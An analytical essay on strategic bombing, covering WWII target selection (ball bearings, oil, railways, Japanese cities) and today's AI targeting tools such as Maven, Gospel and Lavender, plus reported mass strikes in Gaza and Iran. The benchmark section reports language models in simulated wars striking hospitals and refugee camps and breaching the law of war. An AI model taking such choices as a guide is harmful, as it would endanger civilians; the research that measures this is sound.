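The economists thought of the enemy's weapons as a pool that production and repair fill and losses drain. Bombing factories reduces the inflow, which shrinks the pool quickly only if losses drain it fast. Germany lost aircraft quickly and submarines slowly, so in March 1943 the unit advised the Allies to bomb aircraft factories but, for submarines, to concentrate on sinking those already in service.

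In April it applied the same reasoning to ball bearings, which reduce friction in engines, vehicles and machines of all kinds. Let S be the number of weapons at the front, W the monthly losses, and P the monthly production that continues despite the shortage. C is the cushion, measured as the number of months for which stocks and goods already in the pipeline keep deliveries going. The time T until the force has shrunk by half is then:

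T = C + (0.5 × S) ÷ (W − P)

If bearing production stops completely, P falls to zero once the cushion has gone. Germany had about 2,000 fighters at the front and lost 650 a month, so it would lose half of them in about 1.5 months (1,000 ÷ 650). It had 10,000 tanks and lost 1,000 a month, so it would lose half of those in five months. The economists expected the whole process to take five months for fighters and nine for tanks, so the cushion is the difference, about 3.5 months for fighters and four for tanks.

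| Weapon | Strength at the front | Monthly losses | Months to lose half without replacements | The unit's estimate after bearing production ends | Implied cushion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 2,000 | 650 | 1.5 | 5 months | 3.5 months |
| Tanks | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 9 months | 4 months |
| Submarines | 300 | 6 | 25 | No decisive effect soon | – |
| Army trucks | 400,000 | 8,000 | 25 | No decisive effect soon | – |

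So the cushion accounts for about 70 per cent of the delay for fighters and a little under half for tanks. It was the part the analysts knew least about, because they could count wrecked aircraft more easily than bearings in a warehouse.

The economists called their assumptions optimistic. The most doubtful was that bearing production would stop completely. If the shortage stopped only half of fighter production, P would be 325 and it would take about three months to lose 1,000 fighters, twice as long as before, not counting the cushion. Losses would probably also fall as the force shrank. Still, the estimate gave planners a deadline. The Allies had to stop bearing production by August 1943 to halve German tank strength by May 1944, in time for an invasion that spring.

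### Schweinfurt

About half of Germany's ball bearings came from plants in and around Schweinfurt, a Bavarian town of 50,000 people. On 17 August 1943 the US Eighth Air Force sent one force of B-17 bombers there and another to a fighter factory at Regensburg. The Schweinfurt force was meant to follow nine minutes behind the Regensburg force, which would draw the German fighters away. But fog delayed the Schweinfurt bombers for hours, giving the German fighters time to land, refuel and rearm. Allied escort fighters lacked the range to go all the way. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt* (2010), the Americans lost 36 bombers on the Schweinfurt raid and 24 on the Regensburg raid.

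In September, Schweinfurt's bearing output was 35 per cent of its earlier level. If the town had made half of Germany's bearings, the country lost about a third of its supply, close to the 38 per cent that Albert Speer, the armaments minister, gave in his memoirs.

The Americans returned on 14 October and bombed more accurately. Speer thought this raid destroyed 67 per cent of the town's capacity. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 60 bombers lost out of 291. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey counts 62 out of 228, probably because it includes only the bombers that took part in the attack itself. Even at the lower rate of about one in five, a crew would have had less than a one per cent chance of surviving a tour of 25 missions. The Eighth Air Force did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months. Arthur Harris, who dismissed bearings as a "panacea" target, did not send RAF Bomber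 Command there until after the third American raid.

The Germans used the pause to put one official in charge, with first claim on workers and materials, and to spread production over more sites. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearings. The bombs had damaged factory buildings far more than the machines inside. Germany also had substantial stocks of bearings, although the Committee of Operations Analysts had believed stocking them was impracticable. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the attacks had "any measurable effect on essential war production".

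Speer agreed that no tank or aircraft had gone unbuilt for lack of bearings, but he said the Allies had thrown away a success they already had. He recalled that stocks would last only six to eight weeks and that factories sent men with knapsacks to collect whatever bearings were ready that day. Speer had a motive to describe a narrow escape, since he had been responsible for the recovery. Still, he had a point about the pause, because the economists' rules called for persistent attack and two raids eight weeks apart were a poor test of them.

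But the Eighth Air Force could not have kept up the raids in 1943 without losing most of its crews. Under the economists' rules, planners also had to weigh the attacker's losses, which made Schweinfurt a bad choice until long-range escorts arrived, and by then the Germans had dispersed the ball-bearing industry.

Rostow doubts that many people in the air forces understood why they were bombing bearings. They usually mentioned fighters and ball bearings together, although the planners expected Germany to protect fighter production from any bearing shortage. Bombing the fighter factories at the same time would even reduce the demand for bearings. *Brian D. Vlaun on Lessons Learned for 21st Century Targeting* (Laird, 2021) discusses *Selling Schweinfurt*, a US Air Force officer's book about the intelligence organisations behind such choices. Each organisation preferred its own kind of analysis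 and had an interest in the targets that this analysis supported.

### Substitution

In 1962 the economist Mancur Olson offered a more general explanation, which the economic historian Mark Harrison describes in a VoxEU column. Olson argued that when an attacker cuts off a supposedly essential product, the enemy diverts it from less important uses, finds substitutes, and moves workers and capital into making more of it.

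He was criticizing a view of the economy that many American planners shared. Harrison and Voth (2025), in *War of attrition*, connect it with Wassily Leontief, who had developed a method for tracing what each industry buys from the others. During the war Leontief worked for the Office of Strategic Services, the intelligence agency that staffed most of the London unit. In a simple model of this kind, each product requires its inputs in fixed proportions. If every tank needs a certain number of bearings, a third fewer bearings means a third fewer tanks.

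Suppose that half of all ball bearings go into machines that could run on plain bearings, which have no balls or rollers. Germany could then lose half its supply without building fewer tanks, though some of its other machines would run less well. According to Olson, a high proportion of German ball bearings did go into such uses. He found similar flexibility in Britain's food supply. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half their rate in the first nine months of the war, yet people were eating about as many calories as before.

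The London economists took substitution into account. They asked British ministries how much of each component went to military and civilian uses, and their rules allowed for a resourceful enemy. Their main mistake, shared by almost everyone in London and Washington, was to underestimate Germany's spare capacity, which was large partly because its leaders had planned for a short war. *The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that J. K. Galbraith, one of the directors of the post-war survey, calculated that Hitler did not truly mobilise the economy until late in the war.

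German manufacturers had far more capacity for building airframes than they had been using, so aircraft production could rise despite the bombing. In February 1944 and the weeks that followed, the Americans bombed every known aircraft plant in Germany. Yet the German air force accepted more aircraft in March than in January, and 39,807 in all of 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942, before the raids on the plants began. A special staff also helped sustain production by dividing the work among small sites.

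Yet by spring 1944 German fighters could no longer stop the bombers. The new long-range P-51 escorts had orders to seek out German fighters, and claimed more than 1,100 in each of the first three months of the year. Those claims were probably too high, since gunners on the August raid had claimed 288 fighters when Germany lost at most 35. But Germany was also losing experienced pilots, whom it could not replace as quickly as aircraft. The Allies had depleted the German fighter force without stopping the supply of new aircraft. The bombers contributed by forcing the Germans to send up fighters to defend the factories, but the planners had expected the damage to the factories to matter more.

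Olson argued that a rich economy can adapt because most products have many inessential uses, but he acknowledged that enough supply must survive for the essential ones. German oil supply fell close to that minimum in 1944. Germany had built plants to make fuel from coal because it had little oil of its own, so the plants under attack were already a substitute for crude oil.

### Oil, railway yards or bridges

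Before the invasion of Normandy, General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander, had to choose targets for the heavy bombers. The American commander Carl Spaatz and the economists wanted to bomb oil. They counted 23 synthetic plants and 31 refineries that made over 90 per cent of the Axis supply. Germany's stocks of finished fuel would last only a few months of military operations, so losing more than half of output would leave its armies less mobile and short of supplies.

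Arthur Tedder, Eisenhower's deputy, supported a plan by Solly Zuckerman, who had studied the bombing of Hull and Birmingham and then advised Tedder in the Mediterranean. Zuckerman wanted a large attack on French and Belgian marshalling yards, where railways sort wagons into trains. He argued that wrecking the yards would disorganise the whole railway system and slow German reinforcements, and pointed to similar attacks in Sicily and southern Italy in 1943.

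Eisenhower chose the railway yards on 25 March 1944 because nobody could guarantee that bombing oil would weaken German forces in the west within 30 days of the landing. The economists had conceded in their own draft that the Germans would not feel the loss in that period if the bombers destroyed less than half of oil production in the next three months. Eisenhower's decision was reasonable, since he needed help on the beaches in June and the oil plan would not produce results until the autumn.

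But he had not seen all the options. In February the economists had written a plan to cut the railways at bridges, junctions and stretches of open line, and to bomb fuel and ammunition dumps. They had examined the Sicilian evidence and found it doubtful. Air forces in Italy were switching from bombing yards to bombing bridges, because military trains can still get through a damaged yard on a few repaired tracks but can't cross a broken bridge. The economists expected their plan to take much less effort, which would have left heavy bombers free to start bombing oil targets.

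The direct alternative to bombing the railway yards was to bomb bridges. But Spaatz had decided not to promote a separate plan for the ground battle, and his headquarters sent up only the oil plan. According to Rostow, Eisenhower "was never informed" that a full railway plan without the yards existed. He therefore had to choose between bombing oil to weaken Germany over several months and bombing the yards to isolate Normandy within weeks.

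In early May a handful of P-47 fighter-bombers destroyed the Seine bridge at Vernon and damaged several others. Days before, the air headquarters for the invasion had said it could attack bridges only if other tasks allowed. By D-Day every Seine bridge between Paris and the sea was out of action.

That is strong evidence that the bridges were a practical target, but it does not prove that attacking the yards was useless. The Allies bombed both, and the delays to German trains reflected the combined damage. The participants were also poor judges of their own plans. An economist from the unit helped write two army intelligence papers that found the attacks on the yards inadequate. On the other side, Parks notes in *Asymmetries and the Identification of Legitimate Military Objectives* that Zuckerman wrote the conclusions of the British post-war survey, which supported his own position.

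### What the attacks on oil and transport did

American bombers made a preliminary attack on the synthetic oil plants on 12 May 1944, but the main attacks came only after D-Day. The plants produced an average of 316,000 tons a month before the raids, 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Their output of aviation petrol fell even faster, from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September.

The Germans responded much as they had at Schweinfurt. They appointed another official with overriding powers and put as many as 350,000 people to work on repairs and new sites. But an oil plant is a connected system of pipes and vessels, which is much harder to divide among small workshops than a bearing factory. This time the bombers also came back. Workers at Leuna, the largest plant, restored partial production within about ten days of the first raid, and the Americans bombed it again on 28 May.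 The Allies attacked Leuna 22 times and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs on it, half as much again as they dropped on the whole ball-bearing industry. From the first raid to the end of the war, the plant's output averaged 9 per cent of capacity.

The fuel shortage affected the fighting at the front. Germany had nearly exhausted its fuel stocks within six months, and it cut pilot training further. Its armies counted on capturing Allied fuel when they attacked in the Ardennes in December, and many tank units ran out. In early 1945 the Soviet army overran German forces that had massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula but had no petrol to move them. The fall in nitrogen output also left the German army short of explosives, and factories began to fill shells partly with rock salt.

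The evidence for bombing transport comes mainly from a later campaign than the one Eisenhower had approved. In September and October 1944 the Allies turned to railways and canals in Germany itself. Freight-car loadings fell from about 900,000 in one week of August 1944 to 214,000 in the first week of March 1945. Coal could no longer leave the Ruhr, the industrial region that supplied much of the country, and some locomotives eventually stood idle for lack of coal. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey calls this campaign "the decisive blow" to the German economy.

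The Committee of Operations Analysts ranked transport ninth in 1943 because it expected limited attacks to achieve little. It was probably right at the time, since the Allies dropped 150,700 tons of bombs on Germany in all of 1943, compared with 481,400 tons in the second half of 1944. Harrison (2020), in *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy*, similarly concludes that attacks on production had at best small effects on Germany's war supplies, but that attacks on transport may have had far-reaching effects once they reached a certain scale.

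Historians still disagree about which target was best. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites one who thinks coal, and therefore the railways, was the key to the German economy, and another who chose oil after studying intercepted German signals. Haywood Hansell, a former Tactical School teacher who helped plan the American campaign, thought in retrospect that electricity should have come first.

Whether oil or transport was the better target depends partly on the aim. Attacks on transport did more to stop the economy as a whole, but output held up fairly well until November 1944, and Allied armies overran much of the front before the collapse had its full effect there. The fuel shortage affected German aircraft and tanks sooner. For a planner who wanted to weaken the armed forces within months, the evidence favours oil. But the two campaigns overlapped so closely that nobody can say exactly how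 much each contributed.

### Where the two schools overlapped in practice

American crews aimed at factories, but they usually had to fly in formation and release their bombs together, so the bombs landed in a pattern. The Army Air Forces defined the target area as a circle with a radius of 1,000 feet around the aiming point, or about 72 acres. Over the whole war, only about 20 per cent of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell inside it. By October 1944, the Eighth Air Force was landing 41.5 per cent of its bombs inside the circle when crews could see the target, but only 5 per cent when they relied on radio or radar aids. Rostow calls the method "pattern bombing" and says that few targets were larger than the smallest pattern. Synthetic oil plants were among the exceptions, which is another reason they suited the bombers of 1944.

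British area raids could reduce production. The economic historian Adam Tooze argues that the RAF's attacks on the Ruhr in 1943 stopped the growth of German arms output. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found a smaller effect. Steel production in the Ruhr fell by about 10 per cent during the attacks and did not fully recover that year. The steelworks lost more output to air-raid alarms than to bomb damage. The Survey found that production in the ten cities it studied in detail usually recovered substantially within a few weeks, largely because most factories stood on the outskirts while the bombs fell in the centre.

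Total German arms production kept rising until the summer of 1944, but it might have risen faster without the raids. The evidence is clearer for the much heavier attacks of late 1944. Ruhr steel output fell by 80 per cent between June and December, mostly because the raids cut off gas, water, electricity and transport. These attacks on cities and railways had the effect that the industrial-web theorists had wanted, even though crews were often not aiming at a particular plant.

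In Japan the Americans changed from one method to the other. From November 1944 their B-29 bombers flew from the Mariana Islands against aircraft factories, especially engine plants, to weaken Japan before an invasion. They bombed from about 30,000 feet, and fewer than 10 per cent of their bombs hit the target areas. The raids pushed the Japanese into a hasty dispersal that made engine production fall faster. But the results were slow, and the bombers had dropped only 7,180 tons by early March.

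On 9 March 1945 the B-29s attacked Tokyo at night from an average of about 7,000 feet, with incendiaries instead of high explosive. Japan had few night fighters and weak anti-aircraft defences, and at the lower altitude each aircraft could carry more bombs. The raid burned 15 square miles of the most densely populated part of the city. Within ten days the bombers had burned 31 square miles of Tokyo, Nagoya, Osaka and Kobe and lost 22 aircraft. By the end of the war they had aimed 104,000 tons of bombs at 66 urban areas and 14,150 tons at aircraft factories.

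Supporters could defend the fire raids as attacks on production because plants with fewer than 250 workers made half of Tokyo's industrial output, and many of them burned. But this argument did not apply to most of the houses, because Japanese industry had almost stopped using home workshops by 1944. In 39 cities that the United States Strategic Bombing Survey studied, production in July 1945 was 27 per cent of its peak in damaged plants and 54 per cent in undamaged ones. Bombing clearly reduced output, but even the undamaged plants had lost almost half of theirs. Some of this loss came from absent workers and disruption around the plants, and much of it from the sinking of Japan's merchant ships. Many of the burned-out refineries had no oil left, and many steelworks were short of ore and coke.

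The Survey thought that the railways would have been a better target. It estimated that 650 B-29 flights with 5,200 tons of high explosive could have cut the network at a ferry, a set of tunnels, and 19 bridges and exposed stretches of line, with further raids to keep it cut. This would have stopped coal shipments and, soon after, most trains. The Survey made this estimate with hindsight, and the B-29s' early record gives reason to doubt that they would have hit so many bridges so easily. But 5,200 tons is only a twentieth of the tonnage that they aimed at cities. The Americans did eventually adopt a railway plan, and the attack was just getting under way when Japan surrendered.

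## How AI systems produce and rank lists of targets

In 1943 the Committee of Operations Analysts thought that about sixty well-chosen targets might be enough to paralyse Germany's war effort. In 2021 an Israeli directorate that uses AI produced 100 new targets a day during eleven days of fighting in Gaza, according to Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli army at the time. Software has made it much easier to find things to bomb, but it is less clear whether it helps anyone decide which of them are worth bombing. That depends on what the programs do at each stage and what their rankings measure.

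### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. Google worked on it first but withdrew in 2018 after protests by employees. The data company Palantir took over and built the Maven Smart System. The fullest public account is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Together with other public descriptions, it gives roughly this sequence:

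1. Data come in from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted communications and documents. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024 and has added more since. Maven also cross-references existing intelligence databases, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026).
2. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. They attach a confidence score, as Vision of Humanity explains, and a person can check the label.
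3. Maven puts everything on one map, where staff used to work across eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, says they once spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.
4. An operator nominates a target. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, a critical essay that relies on product demonstrations and training material, describes three clicks that turn a point on the map into a formal detection. The target then moves across a board whose columns represent stages of the decision.
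5. An algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for the strike by time to target, distance and fuel. It also considers weapon stocks and past performance, according to a Guardian report that The Decoder summarises.
6. An officer chooses an option and either orders the strike or sends the package up for approval. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported.

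The ranking in step 5 compares weapons for a target that somebody has already picked, so it does not show which targets matter most. Defense One cites Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, who explains that before a war begins, intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A strategy directorate later turns the database into a war plan.

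Maven's best-documented benefit is saving staff time. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The exercises tested how fast a small team could process targets, but not how well it chose them.

### What language models add

Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions and write, were added to Maven late. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude onto classified networks. The Pentagon and Anthropic have since fallen out over the terms of its use. Users can question the system in ordinary language, have it analyse documents and build their own assistants. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the US agency for satellite intelligence, says language models can also find patterns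 over time in thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action.

There are conflicting accounts of what Claude did in the Iran war. Reece (2026) quotes a Washington Post passage in which two people said that Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates and ranked them by importance. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command had used Claude to identify targets. Klare (2026) goes further in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writing that commanders can use the combined Maven and Claude system to list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance, and get a new list after the system has reviewed damage reports.

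Defense One, relying on Joshi, counters that Claude helps Maven's other parts work together and does not directly recommend targets. Artificial Bureaucracy adds that no language model in Maven detects targets, combines sensor data or matches weapons to targets, and that public debate about Claude has distracted people from the rest of the system.

The critics are probably right about detection, because Maven had computer vision for that years before it had Claude. But a model can rank targets without detecting them. If a planner asks for all Iranian air-defence radars in order of importance, Claude might only translate the request into a database search, and the order would come from criteria that people had entered. Or it might rank the radars itself, using what it learned in training. The Post's wording fits both possibilities, and the public evidence does not settle which one happened.

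### Gospel and Lavender

Israel created its targeting directorate in 2019 because its air force kept running out of known targets after a few weeks of fighting, according to RUSI, a British defence institute. The directorate's hundreds of soldiers and analysts build a bank of targets from drone footage, intercepted communications and data on people's movements. Gospel, an AI system called Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other sites for this bank.

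On 2 November 2023 the army's spokesperson confirmed Gospel's general purpose, describing it as a way to use "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". The army also says it aims for a "complete match" between the system's recommendation and a human analyst's before a strike.

Most of the detail comes from *'A mass assassination factory'*, an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call that draws on seven unnamed current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They said Gospel automatically recommends attacks on the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. One source who had worked in the directorate said staff follow a checklist and that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

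Five of the sources said that each file on a private home includes the number of civilians the strike may kill. Under a general order of "Collateral Damage 5", officers may attack any target for which that number is five or less. A commander can therefore make many more targets available by raising the limit, without learning anything new about the enemy.

Noah Sylvia of RUSI doubts that Gospel is as capable as this. He argues that a program that weighed so many kinds of data, produced a finished target and estimated civilian deaths would be far ahead of anything other armies used, and that commanders would hardly trust it. He thinks it more likely that software finds patterns and people create the targets. Information now public about Maven weakens the first part of his argument, since Maven also combines many kinds of data and recommends how to strike. The second part conflicts with what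 the officers described. Lucy Suchman, who studies how people work with machines, objects that outsiders do not know how the army checks its data, or what assumptions lie behind a category such as "persons of interest". Her objection applies however capable Gospel is.

Lavender lists people. In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* reported that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army had relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. A third program, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a marked person came home (The Conversation), so the list of people also gave the army a list of houses. Officers had general approval to adopt Lavender's lists without checking why the machine had chosen someone, according to a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024).

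The army confirms much less. It says that its intelligence officers use AI, but that the output is only advisory and humans make the key decisions, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports. The Guardian also published the six officers' accounts, but it got them from +972, according to Fortune (2024), so the two outlets do not confirm each other independently. The accounts are good evidence of how some units worked, but weaker evidence for a total such as 37,000, which nobody outside the army can check.

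### Targets proposed and targets struck

Reports about these systems often mix counts of proposed targets with counts of struck targets. A proposed target is a file that someone may still reject, while a struck target is one that an officer approved and a weapon was sent to hit. The table lists the two counts separately, with a dash where the source gives no figure. The later rate for Iran is a CSIS estimate cited in *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026).

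| Campaign | Targets proposed | Targets struck | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, some years before the directorate | 50 a year | – | Kochavi, in +972 Magazine |
| Gaza, 2014 (51 days) | – | 5,266 to 6,231, or 103 to 122 a day | +972 Magazine |
| Gaza, 2021 (11 days) | 100 new ones a day | 1,500, or 136 a day | +972 Magazine |
| Gaza, October–November 2023 (35 days) | – | 15,000, or 429 a day | Israeli army, in +972 Magazine |
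| Iran, planning before the war | Hundreds | – | Washington Post, in Reece |
| Iran, first 24 hours | – | More than 1,000 | CSIS |
| Iran, after three weeks | – | 300 to 500 a day | Pigman |
| Iran, total by 9 April 2026 | – | More than 13,000 | Central Command, in Vision of Humanity |

Kochavi's comparison makes the change look larger than it was. A hundred targets a day is 730 times as many as 50 a year, but he was comparing a war with quiet years. Israel struck more than 5,000 targets in 2014, before the directorate existed. The daily rate of strikes in 2023 was about four times the 2014 rate and three times the 2021 rate.

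The larger change was in how long Israel could sustain its strikes. Intelligence sources told +972 that the air force, at 100 to 200 strikes a day, had run out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. In 2023 it attacked much faster for five weeks and still had targets. A senior officer told the Jerusalem Post that year that the army could generate targets faster than it attacked them. Software was only part of the reason. The army had also broadened its definition of a target, which lengthens a list even when people compile it by hand. It had begun to mark the homes of junior Hamas members, which it had not regularly done before, and it was bombing far more of the high-rises and public buildings that it called "power targets".

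The American figures should be read with similar care. CSIS calls the 1,000 strikes of the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Cooper described the operation as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. Maven did not exist in 2003, so the two comparisons can hardly measure the same thing.

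The first day is also a poor test of how fast the software produces targets, because planners had prepared for it. A school in Minab that American forces hit that morning had been on a target list for years as a military building. Strikes averaged about 340 a day over the first 38 days. Even this pace did not last, if the reports from July are right that the Americans had mostly used up their list. The totals leave out the proposals that officers rejected, so they do not show how selective anyone was.

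### What a score measures

A program can rank targets by how closely they resemble known examples or by how well they meet criteria that someone has set. The two kinds of score may look alike on a screen even though they measure different things.

Developers train a vision model on labelled pictures of, say, missile launchers, and it learns to give high confidence scores to new pictures that look like them. A score of 0.9 indicates a very close match, but only testing under conditions similar to those of actual use can show whether the model is right nine times out of ten when it gives that score.

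A system that rates people's suspected ties to an armed group would normally work the same way. People get a high rating if their records resemble those of people the army already believes are members. Officers then choose a cutoff, and if they lower it from 90 to 80 out of 100, the list grows even though nobody has learned anything new about the people on it.

Priority scores depend on criteria and on how much weight each one gets. A made-up formula shows how this works:

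Priority = 0.5 × importance + 0.3 × urgency + 0.2 × ease of attack

Suppose a planner rates a radar site at 8, 9 and 7 out of 10 on three criteria, and a fuel depot at 9, 3 and 8. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the radar scores 8.1 and the depot 7.0. If the planner changes the weights to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the radar scores 8.0 and the depot 8.3. The order reverses, although the facts about both targets are the same. Most of the judgment is in choosing the weights and defining "importance".

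In 1943 the London economists forecast when a shortage of ball bearings would halve German strength, and other people could dispute every number they used. A priority score includes no such forecast, so nothing that happens later can prove it wrong.

Scoring targets one at a time also leaves out how they work together. Each Seine bridge was worth bombing in 1944 only if the Allies could destroy the others too. Software could be written to rank whole sets of targets and estimate when their loss would affect the enemy, but the public descriptions of Maven, Gospel and Lavender include nothing like it. Joshi criticizes the American campaign for having "operational excellence" but no "causal mechanism" to connect the targets with the aims of the war.

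Military staffs lost sight of that connection before they had AI. Artificial Bureaucracy cites a British wartime evaluation that counted a bomber's cost as paid off after one flight against a German city, and everything after that as "clear profit". During the Kosovo war in 1999, the NATO commander Wesley Clark demanded 2,000 targets, and his staff found it easy to link almost anything to the Serbian government. But when skilled people had to prepare every file by hand, planners had a practical reason to argue about which targets deserved the effort. Software that fills the list in minutes removes much of that reason.

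For some aims, a commander needs a long list of targets. Klare reports that the White House said the first 13,000 targets in Iran included 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 in Iran's industrial base. The theory of effect for air defences is short, because a destroyed launcher cannot shoot at aircraft, and each additional loss makes flying safer. For a factory, planners still have to work out how much lost production the enemy can absorb, and finding more factories faster does not help with that.

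### Tests of language models as target choosers

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how three language models choose targets in a simulated air war. In each run, one model made the decisions for all six invented countries, which fought for 14 turns. Every turn, each country picked three actions from a menu of 30 that ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Five of the actions were strikes on civilian places, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and another five were strikes on dual-use objects, which serve both civilians and armed forces, such as a bridge or a power station. Each model played 30 runs, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

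| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The first column looks worse than the second because it counts a run if any of the six countries strikes a civilian target even once. Each country takes three actions in each of 14 turns, which makes 252 choices per run. LLaMA-3.1 therefore chose a civilian target about 1.4 per cent of the time, and Gemini-2.5 about 0.4 per cent. Picking actions at random would have produced 42 civilian strikes per run. The models clearly avoided such targets, but not reliably enough for a system that might make thousands of recommendations.

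The models' choices also became more harmful as the war went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use strike an expected number of deaths based on three real attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average rose from 16.5 expected deaths per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The number of civilian strikes did not differ significantly by region.

Drinkall warns that the set-up may have encouraged aggression, since half of the available actions were strikes. The models were also general-purpose versions with no military training, and they were assigned the role of national leaders. If Defense One is right about what Claude does in Maven, Claude has never been used in such a role.

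*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on more realistic tasks. It gave nine models 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asked for a course of action. Three experts in military law wrote checklists for grading the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92 per cent of the places where a legal limit applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85 per cent. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied in only 31 to 38.5 per cent. Armies might want such models near the front, where connections are poor. Compressing the weakest of the three to save memory reduced its compliance from 31 to 7.5 per cent.

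Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of all violations, attacks on protected sites 27 per cent, and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19 per cent. Models that identified more of the legal limits in a scenario also broke fewer of them, so the main problem seems to have been failing to identify a limit. One weakness of the grading is that the three language models that applied the experts' checklists were among the nine under test.

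A model can answer questions about the law of war accurately and still order strikes on civilian targets in a simulation. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and accuracy ranged from about 81 to 95 per cent. GPT-4o was among the best, with 95.4 per cent, yet it ordered at least one strike on a civilian target in about a third of Drinkall's simulation runs. A likely reason is that an exam question identifies the relevant rule, while in a simulated war the model has to recognise that a rule applies.

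None of the three tests measured whether a model's targets would have helped to win the war. *WARBENCH* graded target selection, but only in single local engagements. Drinkall's simulation comes closer, because the models had to write down their reasoning each turn before they chose. Drinkall kept these notes for later research, and they could show whether a model's reasons for bombing a railway station include any account of how losing the station would affect the enemy.

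## Who decides what the list is for: morale and production aims in recent campaigns

People, not the program that lists targets, choose between breaking morale, stopping production and destroying the enemy's forces, though they may never write that choice down. They make it by deciding which kinds of object count as targets, how much each kind counts in a ranking, and how many targets the staff must deliver. If an army tells its analysts that a tower block with one militant office in it is a target, software can help them look for tower blocks as well as rocket launchers.

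In the recent campaigns with the best public evidence, people set the aims, though language models complicate this a little. If a planner asks one to rank targets by importance without defining the term, it might put power stations above radars for reasons nobody at headquarters has considered. That would transfer judgment to the model, but a commander can take it back by stating the aim.

### Power targets in Gaza

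The Israeli officers who spoke to +972 Magazine divided the targets in Gaza roughly into four groups. Two of them, ordinary military targets (such as rocket launchers) and Hamas's tunnels, belong to the enemy's forces. The third is the homes of suspected militants, which the army bombs to kill the person inside. The fourth, "power targets", covers residential towers in the middle of cities and public buildings such as universities, banks and government offices. On 11 October 2023 the army's spokesperson said that 1,329 of the 2,687 targets bombed in the first five days of the war, just under half, were power targets.

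Three intelligence sources who had helped plan or carry out such strikes in earlier wars said the purpose was to put "civil pressure" on Hamas. This is the morale theory of the 1940s applied to Gaza: destroying a tower shocks the city's residents, they turn on Hamas, and Hamas stops fighting. In Germany, frightening civilians did not change policy, and one security source said it did not work in Gaza either. Israel brought down nine high-rises in 2021, and the source, who had followed Hamas, "heard firsthand how much they did not care". The same source said the strikes were also meant to show the Israeli public an image of victory.

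The army rejects this account. It told +972 Magazine that it attacks military targets, not civilians, that Hamas places its fighters and equipment among civilians, and that it had made more than 25,000 live phone calls to warn people near targets. Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, said every attack had a legitimate military target, but added that the air force was hitting entire neighbourhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner".

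Both accounts could be true of the same building. A source recalled orders in earlier wars to look for high-rises "with half a floor that can be attributed to Hamas". A tower may really contain a Hamas office and still be on the list because its collapse will frighten the city. The British air staff had settled on the same combination in 1923. One way to tell the aims apart is to ask whether destroying the office alone would have satisfied the attacker. According to one source, the army could have hit what it found in some of these towers with more accurate weapons. If so, it needed some other reason to bring down the whole building.

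The sources know the purpose mostly from earlier wars, when the army emptied the towers before bombing them, so their account of 2023 is partly inference. But there is also evidence on the record from the 2014 war. The army bombed four large buildings in the last four days of that war, and Israeli officials said at the time that they wanted to show Gazans that "nothing is immune anymore" and to press Hamas into a ceasefire.

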